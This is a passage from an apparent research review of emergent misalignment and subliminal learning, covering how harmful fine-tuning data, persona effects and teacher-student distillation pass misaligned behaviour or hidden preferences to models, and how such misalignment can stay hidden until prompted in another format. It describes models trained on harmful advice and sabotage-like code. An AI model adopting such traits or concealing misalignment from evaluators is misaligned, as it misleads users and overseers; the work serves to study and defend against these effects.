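Transfer could still follow a direction in each of these models, since neither form of the theory requires different datasets to push models in the same direction. In practice, though, a developer cannot assume that a misalignment direction from one model can be used to detect harmful data, or repair the damage, in another model trained on data of a different format.

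## Which resemblance matters: topic, task, format or method

Two texts can be alike in subject, what the user asks for, format, method, or the sort of person who would write them. In ordinary data these similarities tend to occur together. Medical questions are usually requests for advice, for example, and programming questions usually contain code. A correlation between similarity and transfer therefore doesn't show which kind of similarity is responsible, and a developer who guesses wrong will test the model on the wrong inputs. Several teams have tried to vary one kind while holding the others constant.

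### Three subjects and four tasks

To separate subject from task, Askin and colleagues crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each of the twelve combinations has 4,100 training prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless answer. What counts as harmful depends on the task. In a harmful advice answer, the assistant might tell someone who feels well to stop taking an antidepressant at once. In a harmful summary, it might present a warning about owning too many of an employer's shares as praise for doing so.

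The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the harmful answers from each cell separately, then tested every resulting model on all twelve cells. Misalignment was usually highest on prompts that shared the training task, and it fell more when the task changed than when the domain did. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring gave many more harmful answers to tutoring prompts in every subject than models trained on harmful critique. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the assistant tell the user directly what to do.

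The training task also affected how misaligned a model became overall. Averaged over all twelve test cells, OLMo-3-7B gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on tutoring, 52.3% after advice, 46.7% after critique and 24.2% after summarisation. The training subject made much less difference, with averages of 47.9% for finance, 46.1% for medicine and 45.5% for sport.

Part of the low figure for summarisation comes from how Askin and colleagues built the data. They kept a harmful training answer only if its alignment score was below 30, but raised the cutoff to 40 for summaries because the stricter rule excluded summaries that dropped a caveat. The test still counted an answer as harmful only if it scored below 30, so a model that copied its training summaries perfectly could have some answers counted as acceptable. Without summarisation, the gap between tasks shrinks to 16 points,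 still far larger than the gap between subjects.

Some tasks leave more room for a harmful answer than others, so Askin and colleagues balanced a second test set to account for this. It has 240 prompts in 29 domains, from cooking to religion, and their judge rated the room for harm in each prompt as low, medium or high. A user who has "had enough of my husband" and asks what to do leaves a lot of room, while one who asks whether a grandmother's rules for cooking steak are right leaves little. Each task has 20 prompts at each level, so differences between tasks should not simply reflect how easily the prompts allow harm. Misalignment was still usually highest when the training and test tasks matched.

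A harder problem is that subject and task have no common scale. Reckless advice can ruin someone in medicine, finance or sport, so moving between them may be a small step, while moving from advice to summarisation may be a large one. The grid shows that these three subjects matter less than these four tasks, which isn't enough to conclude that subjects matter less than tasks in general.

Askin and colleagues found that resemblance hardly mattered for repair. When they fine-tuned a misaligned model on harmless answers, almost any cell brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. They suspect that the models' earlier safety training makes them easy to realign. Bakman and colleagues, however, needed corrective examples on the right subject. Their models had learned from answers that were harmless in their original setting, so general safety examples may not have contradicted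 anything the models had learned.

### Worlds with adjustable similarity

Askin and colleagues also built artificial languages, which they call worlds, so that they could fully control subject and task. A world contains a few dozen hidden "steps", each standing for an idea. Each step reaches the model only as a short string of tokens from that step's own small grammar. The string varies between occurrences, much as people phrase one idea in different ways.

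A domain is a set of 16 steps and the probabilities of moving from one to another. A prompt is a random walk of three to six steps through a domain, preceded by tokens that identify the task. The task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk. Each task has two valid answers, one labelled "aligned" and the other "misaligned". The labels are arbitrary, since neither answer is harmful.

They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on both aligned and misaligned answers, then fine-tuned it to give only aligned ones. Finally, they trained it for ten steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. In the first world, this produced the following changes.

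| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Rise in misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | first step that occurs once | first step that occurs again | 84 to 93 points |
| Most or least frequent | most frequent step | least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| First or last | last step | first step | 28 to 39 |
| Second or second-last | second step, then last | second-last step, then first | 11 to 21 |
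| Ends or middle | first and last steps | middle step | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority | step that fills over half the walk | first other step | about 0 |

The ranges cover all five domains, including one that has almost nothing in common with the training domain. The effect of task was enormous compared with the small effect of subject.

Askin and colleagues attribute the ranking of tasks by transfer to shared structure, since the tasks with the most transfer also select a step by its count or position. But their own rules fit this explanation badly. A step never follows itself in a walk, so it can fill more than half the walk only in patterns such as A, B, A. On all other walks, the majority task falls back on the last step as its aligned answer and the first as its misaligned one, which is the first-or-last rule. The two tasks are therefore nearly identical, yet results barely moved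 on one and moved by about 30 points on the other.

The model can't simply have carried over a habit of choosing certain positions, either. When no step repeats, the misaligned answer in the trained task is the last step. In the first-or-last task, the last step is the *aligned* answer, so that habit would have made the model look more aligned. Someone who compared the written rules beforehand would not have predicted the results in the table. The results look more like the effect of a shared internal switch between two kinds of answer, with a stronger connection to some tasks than to others. In support of this, adding a single direction to the aligned model's activations, at high strength, cut its aligned answers across all tasks and domains from 96% to 23%.

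In the second world, Askin and colleagues fixed the task and domain similarities in advance. The trained task divides the world's 64 steps into two halves. The aligned answer is the first step in the walk that belongs to one half, and the misaligned answer is the first that belongs to the other. Three related tasks use divisions that overlap with the original to different degrees, and three related domains share some of the original domain's steps and connections. Transfer increased with both kinds of similarity, but it remained substantial when only the domain changed and dropped sharply when the task changed.

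The design of this comparison favours task, because changing the task changes which answers count as misaligned, while changing the domain does not. In the least similar of the related tasks, half of the steps have moved to the other side of the division, so a model that applied the original division perfectly would give the new misaligned answer at most about half the time. Harm in real text isn't tied to one task in this way. The second world shows that task similarity alone can produce the pattern in the grid, but it provides little evidence of how strong that effect should be in ordinary language.

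In these worlds, the effect of resemblance also depends on what the model already knows. In the first world, misalignment spread further to other domains when the aligned model had been more accurate on the task, although that world has only six tasks, which is very few for a correlation. This was partly because well-learned tasks were easier to misalign in the first place, but a weaker trend remained after Askin and colleagues allowed for that. They suggest that a model handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so a change made in one domain reaches the others.

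Pretraining also affected how far misalignment spread. In the second world, the researchers raised the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. The average rate of misaligned answers outside the trained cell then rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. So two models fine-tuned on the same data, with the same resemblance to every test prompt, could still differ in how far the change spreads.

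### The same content in a different format

Li and colleagues tested whether the bad medical advice and unpopular tastes data cause as much misalignment when rewritten as Python. In the original medical data, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect blood donation, and the assistant wrongly replies that they rule it out for at least six months. In the Python version, this false rule becomes a function with fields for the exercise routine, the supplements and the number of weeks since the donor started. They also rewrote the insecure code as conversation, in which a user asks how to check web addresses and the assistant recommends a flawed pattern.

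Misalignment on the eight standard questions fell by an average of 52.5% with the rewritten data. Topic can't explain the fall, because the medical data are about blood donation in both formats. A developer who compared the two versions by subject would treat them as equally risky.

Li and colleagues explain the effect by how closely the training data resemble the standard test questions, which are ordinary chat and so more like advice than code. This explanation fits the medical data and the tastes, which became less like the test questions when rewritten. It fits the insecure code less well, because rewriting it as advice made it more like them. The researchers describe drops for every dataset, and if rewriting insecure code as advice really reduces misalignment, closeness to the test questions can't be the reason. Rewriting may weaken a dataset whether or not it brings the data closer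 to the test questions, for example by making the answers more awkward or less consistent.

The rewriting also changes more than format. In the original insecure-code data, the assistant slips in a flaw without mentioning it, which looks like sabotage. In the advice version, it points out the flaw but dismisses the fix as "unnecessary fussiness", which looks like bad judgement. Similarly, false medical advice goes straight to a person who may act on it, whereas a function containing a false rule might be part of a database nobody uses. So the experiment rules out topic but can't separate the effects of task, format and the assistant's apparent intentions.

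The misalignment may also have become harder to trigger rather than disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues found a model that looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions until a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The models trained on rewritten medical advice might behave the same way. Testing them on the standard questions in code format would show how much of the 52.5% is a real reduction and how much comes from a mismatch between the training format and the test.

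### Method against topic in mathematics

Harmful behaviour is hard to score, and its resemblance to the training data is hard to define. Both are easier in mathematics. Goudarzi and colleagues asked whether a model learns more about a type of maths problem from other problems on the same topic or from problems that use the same method.

The dataset crosses two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting. Invariant reasoning means finding a quantity that never changes. For example, if each move on a blackboard replaces two numbers with their sum, the total stays the same, so you can find the final number without following the moves. In probability, a gambler's expected wealth in a fair game is also constant. Double counting means counting one collection in two ways and setting the results equal. Each of the four combinations has 500 problems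 with worked solutions.

Goudarzi and colleagues train two copies of a model on different problems and compare how many target problems each gets right. When the target is probability problems solved with invariants, one copy trains on combinatorics problems solved with invariants (same method, different topic), and the other trains on probability problems solved with double counting (same topic, different method). They repeat this with each of the four combinations of topic and method as the target.

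The rotation guards against one set of problems simply being better training material. Suppose the accuracy after training on source $\sigma$ and testing on target $\tau$ is

$$A(\sigma \to \tau) = \mu + u_\sigma + v_\tau + w_{\sigma,\tau},$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $u_\sigma$ is the general quality of the source, $v_\tau$ is the ease of the target and $w_{\sigma,\tau}$ is whatever depends on the pair. Both copies face the same target, so $v_\tau$ cancels when one subtracts their scores. Over the four targets, each source serves once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so the $u_\sigma$ terms cancel as well. Only the effect of the match remains.

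Sharing the method was better in all 20 combinations of five base models and four targets, and again in all 20 when the researchers repeated the experiment with new topics and methods.

| Topics | Methods | Average advantage of same method | Similarity to target, same topic | Similarity to target, same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability, combinatorics | invariants, double counting | 10.8 points | 0.739 | 0.705 |
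| number theory, geometry | complement, pigeonhole | 14.3 points | 0.727 | 0.544 |

The similarities in the table are nearest-neighbour scores. By every measure that Goudarzi and colleagues used, the problems that looked more like the target helped less. For Qwen3-4B, training on the same topic lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average, while training on the same method raised it by 9.9. As the training set grew from 150 to 450 problems, the average gain from same-method data rose from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from same-topic data stayed at around 2. Same-method data also kept its advantage under full fine-tuning in four of the five models, and the fifth, Mistral, failed to converge.

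However, the advantage varied widely by method. In the second experiment, it averaged about 25 points when the target used the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two) but only about 4 when the target used complements (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total). Pigeonhole problems may be better training material in general, which the overall average corrects for, or the pigeonhole method may be unusually easy to apply to a new topic.

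A more important limit of the similarity scores is that Goudarzi and colleagues computed them from problem statements, while the models trained on worked solutions. Two solutions that use the pigeonhole principle probably share a lot of wording and structure, even if one is about remainders and the other is about points in a square. An embedding of the solutions might well have ranked the sources correctly. The experiment is strong evidence against choosing data by the topic of the questions, but much weaker evidence against using text similarity in general. It also concerns an ability, and abilities may spread differently from harmful tendencies.

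### Similarity and gains across a thousand models

The mathematics experiments use data designed to separate topic from method. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) instead studied datasets that developers use in practice. They trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. They tested the trained models on twelve benchmarks and reported mainly on ten of the base models.

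BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by matching the tokens of one to their closest counterparts in the other. The BERTScore similarity between each dataset and each benchmark had a correlation of 0.112 with the average gain in performance, which was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, similarity explained about 1% of the variation in gains.

Perplexity predicted gains better. It measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

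$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Datasets with lower perplexity for the base model tended to produce larger gains on many benchmarks. The size of the weight changes in the middle layers also correlated with gains, but nobody can measure those until training is over.

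In the same experiments, mathematics data particularly helped on mathematics benchmarks and code data on code benchmarks, so the low overall correlation does not mean that subject is irrelevant. The correlation may be low because some datasets raise or lower scores on nearly every benchmark. Two general instruction sets, Alpaca and UltraChat, improved most scores. FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores, but not on a question-answering benchmark similar to its own contents. Differences this broad can hide a smaller benefit from matching the subject. Goudarzi and colleagues designed their rotation to cancel this kind of difference, and Harada and colleagues could have done something similar by subtracting each dataset's average gain before computing the correlation. The correlation was also computed from only about 120 pairs of dataset and benchmark, so a true value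 of 0.3 would not be very surprising.

Perplexity has the opposite limitation. A dataset has one perplexity for a given model, regardless of which benchmark is used afterwards. Perplexity can help predict whether the dataset will be useful, but not whether the benefit will appear in code or in history. Developers worried about side effects usually care more about where the effect will appear.

Another result from Harada and colleagues fits the view that transfer depends on the particular model. The same two datasets could complement each other in one base model and conflict in another, though the relationships between benchmarks were much more stable. So even a perfect measure of the similarity between two datasets' text would predict transfer correctly for some models and incorrectly for others.

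### Resemblance in the implied speaker

Some transfer makes sense only if one considers who would have written the training data. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of the model stating that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

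A person who used those bird names would also have counted 38 American states. That connects the two topics, although they share no subject, task or method. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then changes which character it plays as the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

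Bayes' rule makes the idea concrete. Let $x$ be a request for code and $y$ an answer with a security hole in it. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{careful} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x, \text{careful})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})}.$$

Suppose a malicious programmer would leave a security hole in the code half the time and a careful one only once in a hundred. A single example then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both programmers would supply it and the odds would stay the same. This matches the original control experiments, in which training on insecure code written for teaching had little effect on the model's answers to ordinary questions. Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule, so this calculation is only a guide to the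 direction of the change.

Betley's colleague Owain Evans describes a more troubling case in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His team collected 90 facts, such as a favourite kind of music, that were each harmless but together matched Hitler's biography. According to Qureshi, who conducted the interview, a model trained on them began to identify as Hitler. The full list is topically related to Hitler in a sense, because a historian could recognise him from it. But no single fact resembles the resulting behaviour, and an embedding of a music preference would be far from an embedding of Nazi ideology.

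Resemblance of this kind depends on what the model can recognise. Evans reports that training on insecure code caused much less misalignment in weaker models, although other harmful datasets did affect them. He suggests that the weaker models may not have understood why the code was malicious. To understand that, a model has to notice the flaw and realise that an inexperienced user didn't ask for it and won't find it. If he is right, a stronger model could attribute the code to a saboteur while a weaker one attributes it to an ordinary programmer.

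The account's main weakness is that a suitable character is easy to find once the results are known. Insecure code could come from a saboteur, but also from someone careless or badly trained. Old bird names could come from a Victorian naturalist or from a modern collector of antique books. The prediction depends on the probability the model assigns to each of these people, which a reader of the data can only guess.

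Unpopular tastes are a good test because it is far from obvious what character they imply. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that models already misaligned by other data tended to like unpopular music, art and architecture. He then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, with no harmful content, and the model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard questions on average. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B.

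This dataset's subject is about as far from harm as the bird names are from American history, but its task is quite close to the test. The training prompts ask the assistant what it likes, and one of the standard questions similarly asks for its own preference, in this case which historical figures it would invite to dinner. That closeness could help the effect reach the test questions, but it can't be the cause, because Woodruff also trained models on popular tastes expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, and those models became notably less misaligned. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length.

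So the content of the answers mattered, but it isn't clear which aspect. Readers of Woodruff's post noted that the model might have learned to say unpopular things rather than evil ones. Praise for the Nazis is both, so the standard questions can't separate the two. One reader suggested testing whether the model favours popular but harmful advice or unpopular but sound advice. Unpopular answers are also improbable, and training a model on answers to which it assigns low probability may disturb its usual behaviour whatever they express. Another reader proposed having the user explicitly ask for an unpopular taste. An unpopular answer would then be expected and imply nothing odd about the assistant, so any remaining misalignment would have to come from the tastes themselves.

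## What decides where a hidden trait surfaces

Number lists have nothing to do with owls or cats, so their subject can't explain which trait a student picks up from them. Similarity may still matter between the teacher's trait and the trait the student shows. Dong and colleagues found that students of tiger-loving teachers sometimes favour lions. If such mismatches follow a pattern, anyone who knows a teacher's preferences could work out which other traits to test its students for.

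### The trait-transfer matrix

Zhao and Zhong looked for such a pattern among 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. For each trait $z$, a system prompt tells the teacher to love $z$, the teacher produces unrelated data, and a fresh copy of the same model trains on them. Zhao and Zhong then measure how much more likely each of the 30 possible answers $z'$ has become:

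$$SL(z, z') = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{q} \log \frac{p_{z}(z' \mid q)}{p_{0}(z' \mid q)},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model, $p_z$ is the student, and $q$ runs over ten questions such as "Name your favorite color." The results fill a 30 by 30 table, the trait-transfer matrix. Its diagonal holds the usual measure of subliminal learning, and the other 870 entries show what else each student picked up. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a gain of 5 nats by about 150.

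They built 30 of these matrices. For Qwen2.5-7B, the carriers were number lists, random tokens, chemical symbols, solutions to school mathematics problems and Python code. For four other open models of similar size, the carriers were number lists only. The teacher and student always started from the same model.

Raw gains are hard to compare because some students change more than others and some answers rise under almost every teacher. Zhao and Zhong therefore subtracted the row and column averages from each entry and added back the overall average. They sorted the traits in each family into six groups, such as regions for cities and hues for colours, and left out the diagonal. In all 30 matrices, transfer between different traits was stronger within groups than between them. The difference ranged from 0.03 nats, or about 3% in probability, to 5.84 nats, a factor of more than 300. Random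 regroupings of the traits rarely produced a difference as large. However, each student comes from a single training run. The colour test is also less independent than the others because Zhao and Zhong first drew up the colour groups to display the results.

Group averages are more consistent across models than individual pairs of traits. When the five models were compared on number lists, the median correlation between two models' group averages was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. For individual pairs, it was 0.32, 0.30 and 0.13. Results from one model can therefore suggest that a teacher that loves emerald will make another model's students favour greens, but they are little help in predicting which green.

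### When a related trait gains more

Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), and a trait from the same group did in 508 (56.4%). The teacher's trait still gained the most in about a quarter of cases. With 29 other traits, it would do so only about 3% of the time if the gains were random. Many of the other traits' leads were also small, with a lead of more than 1 nat in 46.4% of cases. So students do learn something specific to the teacher's trait, but the answer that gains most is an unreliable guide to what the teacher loved.

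The student of a vermilion-loving teacher is an extreme case.

| Answer | Gain (nats) | Probability multiplied by about | Final share among the 30 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 10.89 | 54,000 | 17.03% |
| scarlet | 6.21 | 500 | 82.87% |
| vermilion | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.0014% |

A test of vermilion alone would show almost no effect, although the student had shifted almost entirely to reds. Early in training, by step 50 of 471, red, scarlet, crimson and vermilion had all gained by similar amounts. Red and scarlet gained more than the other two only after that.

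The other colours changed similarly. At step 43, blue had become less likely under 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had become more likely, so nearly all the students were changing in the same way. The matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns it contains, was 1.09 at that point and rose to 4.74 by the end.

The choice of measure also matters, since red gained the most in the table but scarlet ended up far more likely. A more basic problem is that both columns cover only exact lower-case strings. The starting model gives "blue" a probability of only 0.02%, even though it is by far the most likely of the 30 strings. The matrix therefore describes a small part of what a student might output, and Zhao and Zhong did not check it against freely written answers.

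Amjith and colleagues independently found the same pattern in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, using a model that handles both text and images. Relative to the starting model, "hawk" gained more than "eagle" in students of eagle-loving teachers, and "scarlet" gained more than "crimson" in students of crimson-loving teachers. The teacher's trait gained most in only 5 of 30 students. But when the researchers compared each student with students whose teachers had other traits in the same category, which removes the changes all these students share, the teacher's trait came first in 17 of the 30.

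A student's weights can identify the teacher's trait even when its answers favour a related one. Amjith and colleagues scored 12,688 English words by how strongly a student's LoRA add-on writes in the direction that represents each word. The teacher's trait came first for 24 of the 30 students. Most of the exceptions were cat students, for which "kitten" came first.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, rather than prompting them to, and used Pythia-160M, a small model without any chat training. Transfer was concentrated on the teacher's own animal, more so than in the matrix experiments. Those experiments used different teachers and different models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the more specific transfer.

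### Predicting which trait appears

Zhao and Zhong tested six ways to predict the matrix from the starting model alone, before training any student. Three use entangled numbers, which here means numbers that make the model name a trait when a prompt tells it to love those numbers. The table gives the range of correlations over twelve experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. These experiments also covered 30 trees.

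| Predictor | What it measures | Correlation with the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier shift | whether the prompts for the two traits change the probabilities of the carriers in similar ways | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Entangled-number information | how well the numbers entangled with the answer reveal the teacher's prompt | −0.13 to 0.44 |
| Entangled-number shift | whether the teacher's prompt favours numbers entangled with the answer | −0.04 to 0.29 |
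| Prompt steering | how much the answer gains when the teacher prompt's steering vector is active | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Vector similarity | the cosine between the prompt's vector and a vector trained to produce the answer | 0.28 to 0.81 |
| Entangled-number vector | the cosine between the answer's vector and one for the teacher's most entangled number | −0.04 to 0.21 |

Either prompt steering or vector similarity was the best predictor in every experiment, and both were also the top predictors in Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits Blank and colleagues' finding that students learn a version of the teacher's vector. If "vermilion" and "red" have similar vectors, a student that learns one will partly learn the other. Entangled numbers predict the matrix poorly, which is further evidence against explanations based on single tokens.

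The correlations include the diagonal, where each trait is matched with itself, and this could raise a predictor's score. When Zhao and Zhong left the diagonal out for colours, prompt steering still had a correlation of 0.74, while carrier shift fell to 0.50. With Python code as the carrier, a version of carrier shift reached only 0.04 to 0.26 off the diagonal, so it may be of little use for realistic data.

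Traits in the same group tend to transfer to each other, so ordinary embeddings of the words "vermilion" and "red" might predict the matrix about as well as the model's internal vectors do. The list doesn't include this simple baseline, and until someone tests it, we can't tell whether measuring a model's activations adds anything to comparing the words' meanings.

The vectors do help predict what happens when a teacher favours two colours. Zhao and Zhong trained students on 50 pairs of colours with similar prompt vectors and 50 pairs with opposed ones. In 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposed pairs, the student favoured one colour more than the control student did and the other colour less. These percentages are rough because each pair had one training run and the same colours recur in many pairs.

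### The subject and the attitude towards it

Amjith and colleagues added teachers that hate an animal to test whether students acquire a teacher's love of the animal or just a readiness to mention it. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The students had become readier to mention cats, but mostly had not acquired the hatred. When asked which animal they hate, one of the three students named a cat 60% of the time and the other two almost never did.

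By contrast, students of teachers that hated crimson chose it as their favourite colour in only 3% of answers, against 65% when the teacher loved it. For owls, the figures were 0% and 9%. Even so, both answers were more likely in students of the hating teachers than in the original model, so the subject had partly transferred without showing up in sampled answers.

Where a trait shows also depends on how someone uses the student. Amjith and colleagues used their student models to interpret prompts for an image generator, Qwen-Image. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature," cat students raised the share of images with a cat by 8.9 percentage points. Students of colour-loving teachers hardly changed the colours of the images, although their internal representations had shifted as far towards the colour as the animal students' had towards the animal. The researchers traced this to the generator.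 It takes the colour of a dress mainly from the token "dress" but the choice of animal from the whole prompt, so a small shift spread over every token can change the animal without changing the colour.

### Three ways for a teacher to train a student

In ordinary subliminal learning, the teacher both writes the data and has the trait, so its influence is hard to separate from the data's. Askin and colleagues compared three channels that divide the work differently:

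- In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes responses and the student trains on the text.
- In off-policy distillation, the teacher also writes the responses, but the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the teacher only scores the tokens the student chose.

For a response with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, on-policy distillation reduces the average of

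$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log p_{\text{student}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big].$$

Suppose the student writes a word it had given a 10% probability. If the teacher gives that word 30%, the term is $\log(0.1/0.3) = -1.10$, and training tends to make the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 2%, the term is $+1.61$, and training tends to make it less likely.

The teachers had trained on harmful answers from one cell of the domain-task grid. The students learned from the teachers on 240 general prompts. For the first two channels, Askin and colleagues removed any teacher response that a judge found even mildly misaligned. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers, averaged over all twelve cells of the grid.

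| Model | Teacher | Supervised fine-tuning | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

During on-policy distillation, Askin and colleagues removed the occasional harmful answers that the student wrote by itself before it could train on them. This made almost no difference (39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama), which suggests that on-policy distillation does not simply reinforce those answers.

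Tang and colleagues also got transfer from student-written text, with a different version of the method. Their students continued passages of ordinary prose that mentioned no animals, and were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. The student therefore learns from the teacher's probabilities even for words that don't appear in the text. In a related version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, a teacher with a preference for bears placed bear-related tokens among the ten over a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer dropped sharply but did not disappear. Checking the training text for signs of bears would miss much of the signal, because it is in the teacher's probabilities.

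Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave the student even less to learn from. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model with a strong preference for a particular animal gave each list a single score, and training favoured the lists that scored higher than the rest. Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals, in 48 combinations of model, carrier and animals. In 17 of these, the student's preferences moved towards its judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of the two animals by a factor of only about 1.07, and in several of the 17 combinations the animals that students named hardly changed.

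Kim and Choi explain the failures by dividing transfer into four stages. The judge's preference must affect its scores, the favoured lists must push the student towards the animal, those pushes must build up during training, and the result must reach the student's answers. With syllables, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal made the judge prefer larger or smaller values. Telling the judge to hate the animal mostly left that preference in place, so much of the signal came from the subject rather than the attitude towards it, as with the cats.

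### Swapping the teacher and the writer

In distillation, one model can write the text while another, the teacher, supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues used this to test which of the two determines where the student misbehaves. They took Qwen3-14B models that had become misaligned through different cells of the grid and used one as the teacher and another as the writer. All the writers answered the same general prompts. Each row of the table is one student, and the last four columns show how often it gave misaligned answers in four of the cells.

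| Teacher's harmful training | Writer's harmful training | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical tutoring | medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| medical tutoring | sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| medical tutoring | finance tutoring | 69.5% | 28.0% | 74.2% | 53.2% |
| sports summaries | medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
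| sports summaries | sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |
| finance tutoring | medical tutoring | 53.5% | 34.0% | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| finance tutoring | finance tutoring | 53.0% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 61.3% |

Replacing the writer changed most results by less than five points, and the largest change was 10.4 points. Replacing the medical tutoring teacher with the sports summary teacher cut misalignment on medical tutoring by more than 50 points. Much of that drop is because teachers trained on summaries are less harmful in general. The two tutoring teachers make a better comparison, since their students were about equally misaligned overall. Students of the medical teacher were most misaligned on medical advice, and students of the finance teacher on finance tutoring. The teacher's subject therefore affects where the student misbehaves, even when the training prompts are the same.

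An aligned teacher can also make a student less misaligned, even when the training text is harmful. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students to match an aligned teacher's probabilities on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned them. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen. With the general prompts instead of the harmful examples, it fell below 1% in both models.

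To some extent, the method guarantees this result. In off-policy distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every position, and the text only determines what those positions are. In ordinary fine-tuning, the text itself is the target, so the same 800 examples make a model harmful. A developer who receives a dataset without the teacher's probabilities can't conclude from this experiment that the dataset's content is unimportant.

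A teacher's behaviour doesn't always predict how much of a trait it will pass on, either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic documents to prefer bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but they passed on much less of it. First-person statements gave the teachers a stronger preference than third-person statements did, but reduced transfer.

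### Mathematics prompts and general prompts

The choice of prompts matters far more than the choice of writer. Askin and colleagues replaced the 240 general prompts with 7,500 competition mathematics problems but kept the same misaligned Llama teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the starting model.

| Channel | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
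|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The mathematics students had about twice as many training steps, so a lack of training doesn't explain the gap. The source of the responses doesn't explain it either. With general prompts and a fixed Qwen teacher, misalignment was 62.4% when a Qwen model wrote the text and 58.9% when a Llama model did. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 mathematics problems, off-policy distillation produced 28.0% misalignment on the teacher's own solutions and 21.8% on the dataset's official ones. No misaligned model helped write the official solutions, but they still contained enough positions for some of the teacher's misalignment to transfer.

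Topical similarity could explain the gap between the general prompts and the competition mathematics prompts. The test questions asked for advice and critique in medicine and sport. Some of the general prompts are about health and sport, and half of the full set ask for advice or critique. The mathematics prompts don't share these topics or types of request with the test.

Askin and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that mathematics leaves fewer opportunities for misaligned behaviour. The training rule for off-policy distillation shows how this could work. The gradient on the logit of a token $v$ is

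$$p_{\text{student}}(v) - p_{\text{teacher}}(v).$$

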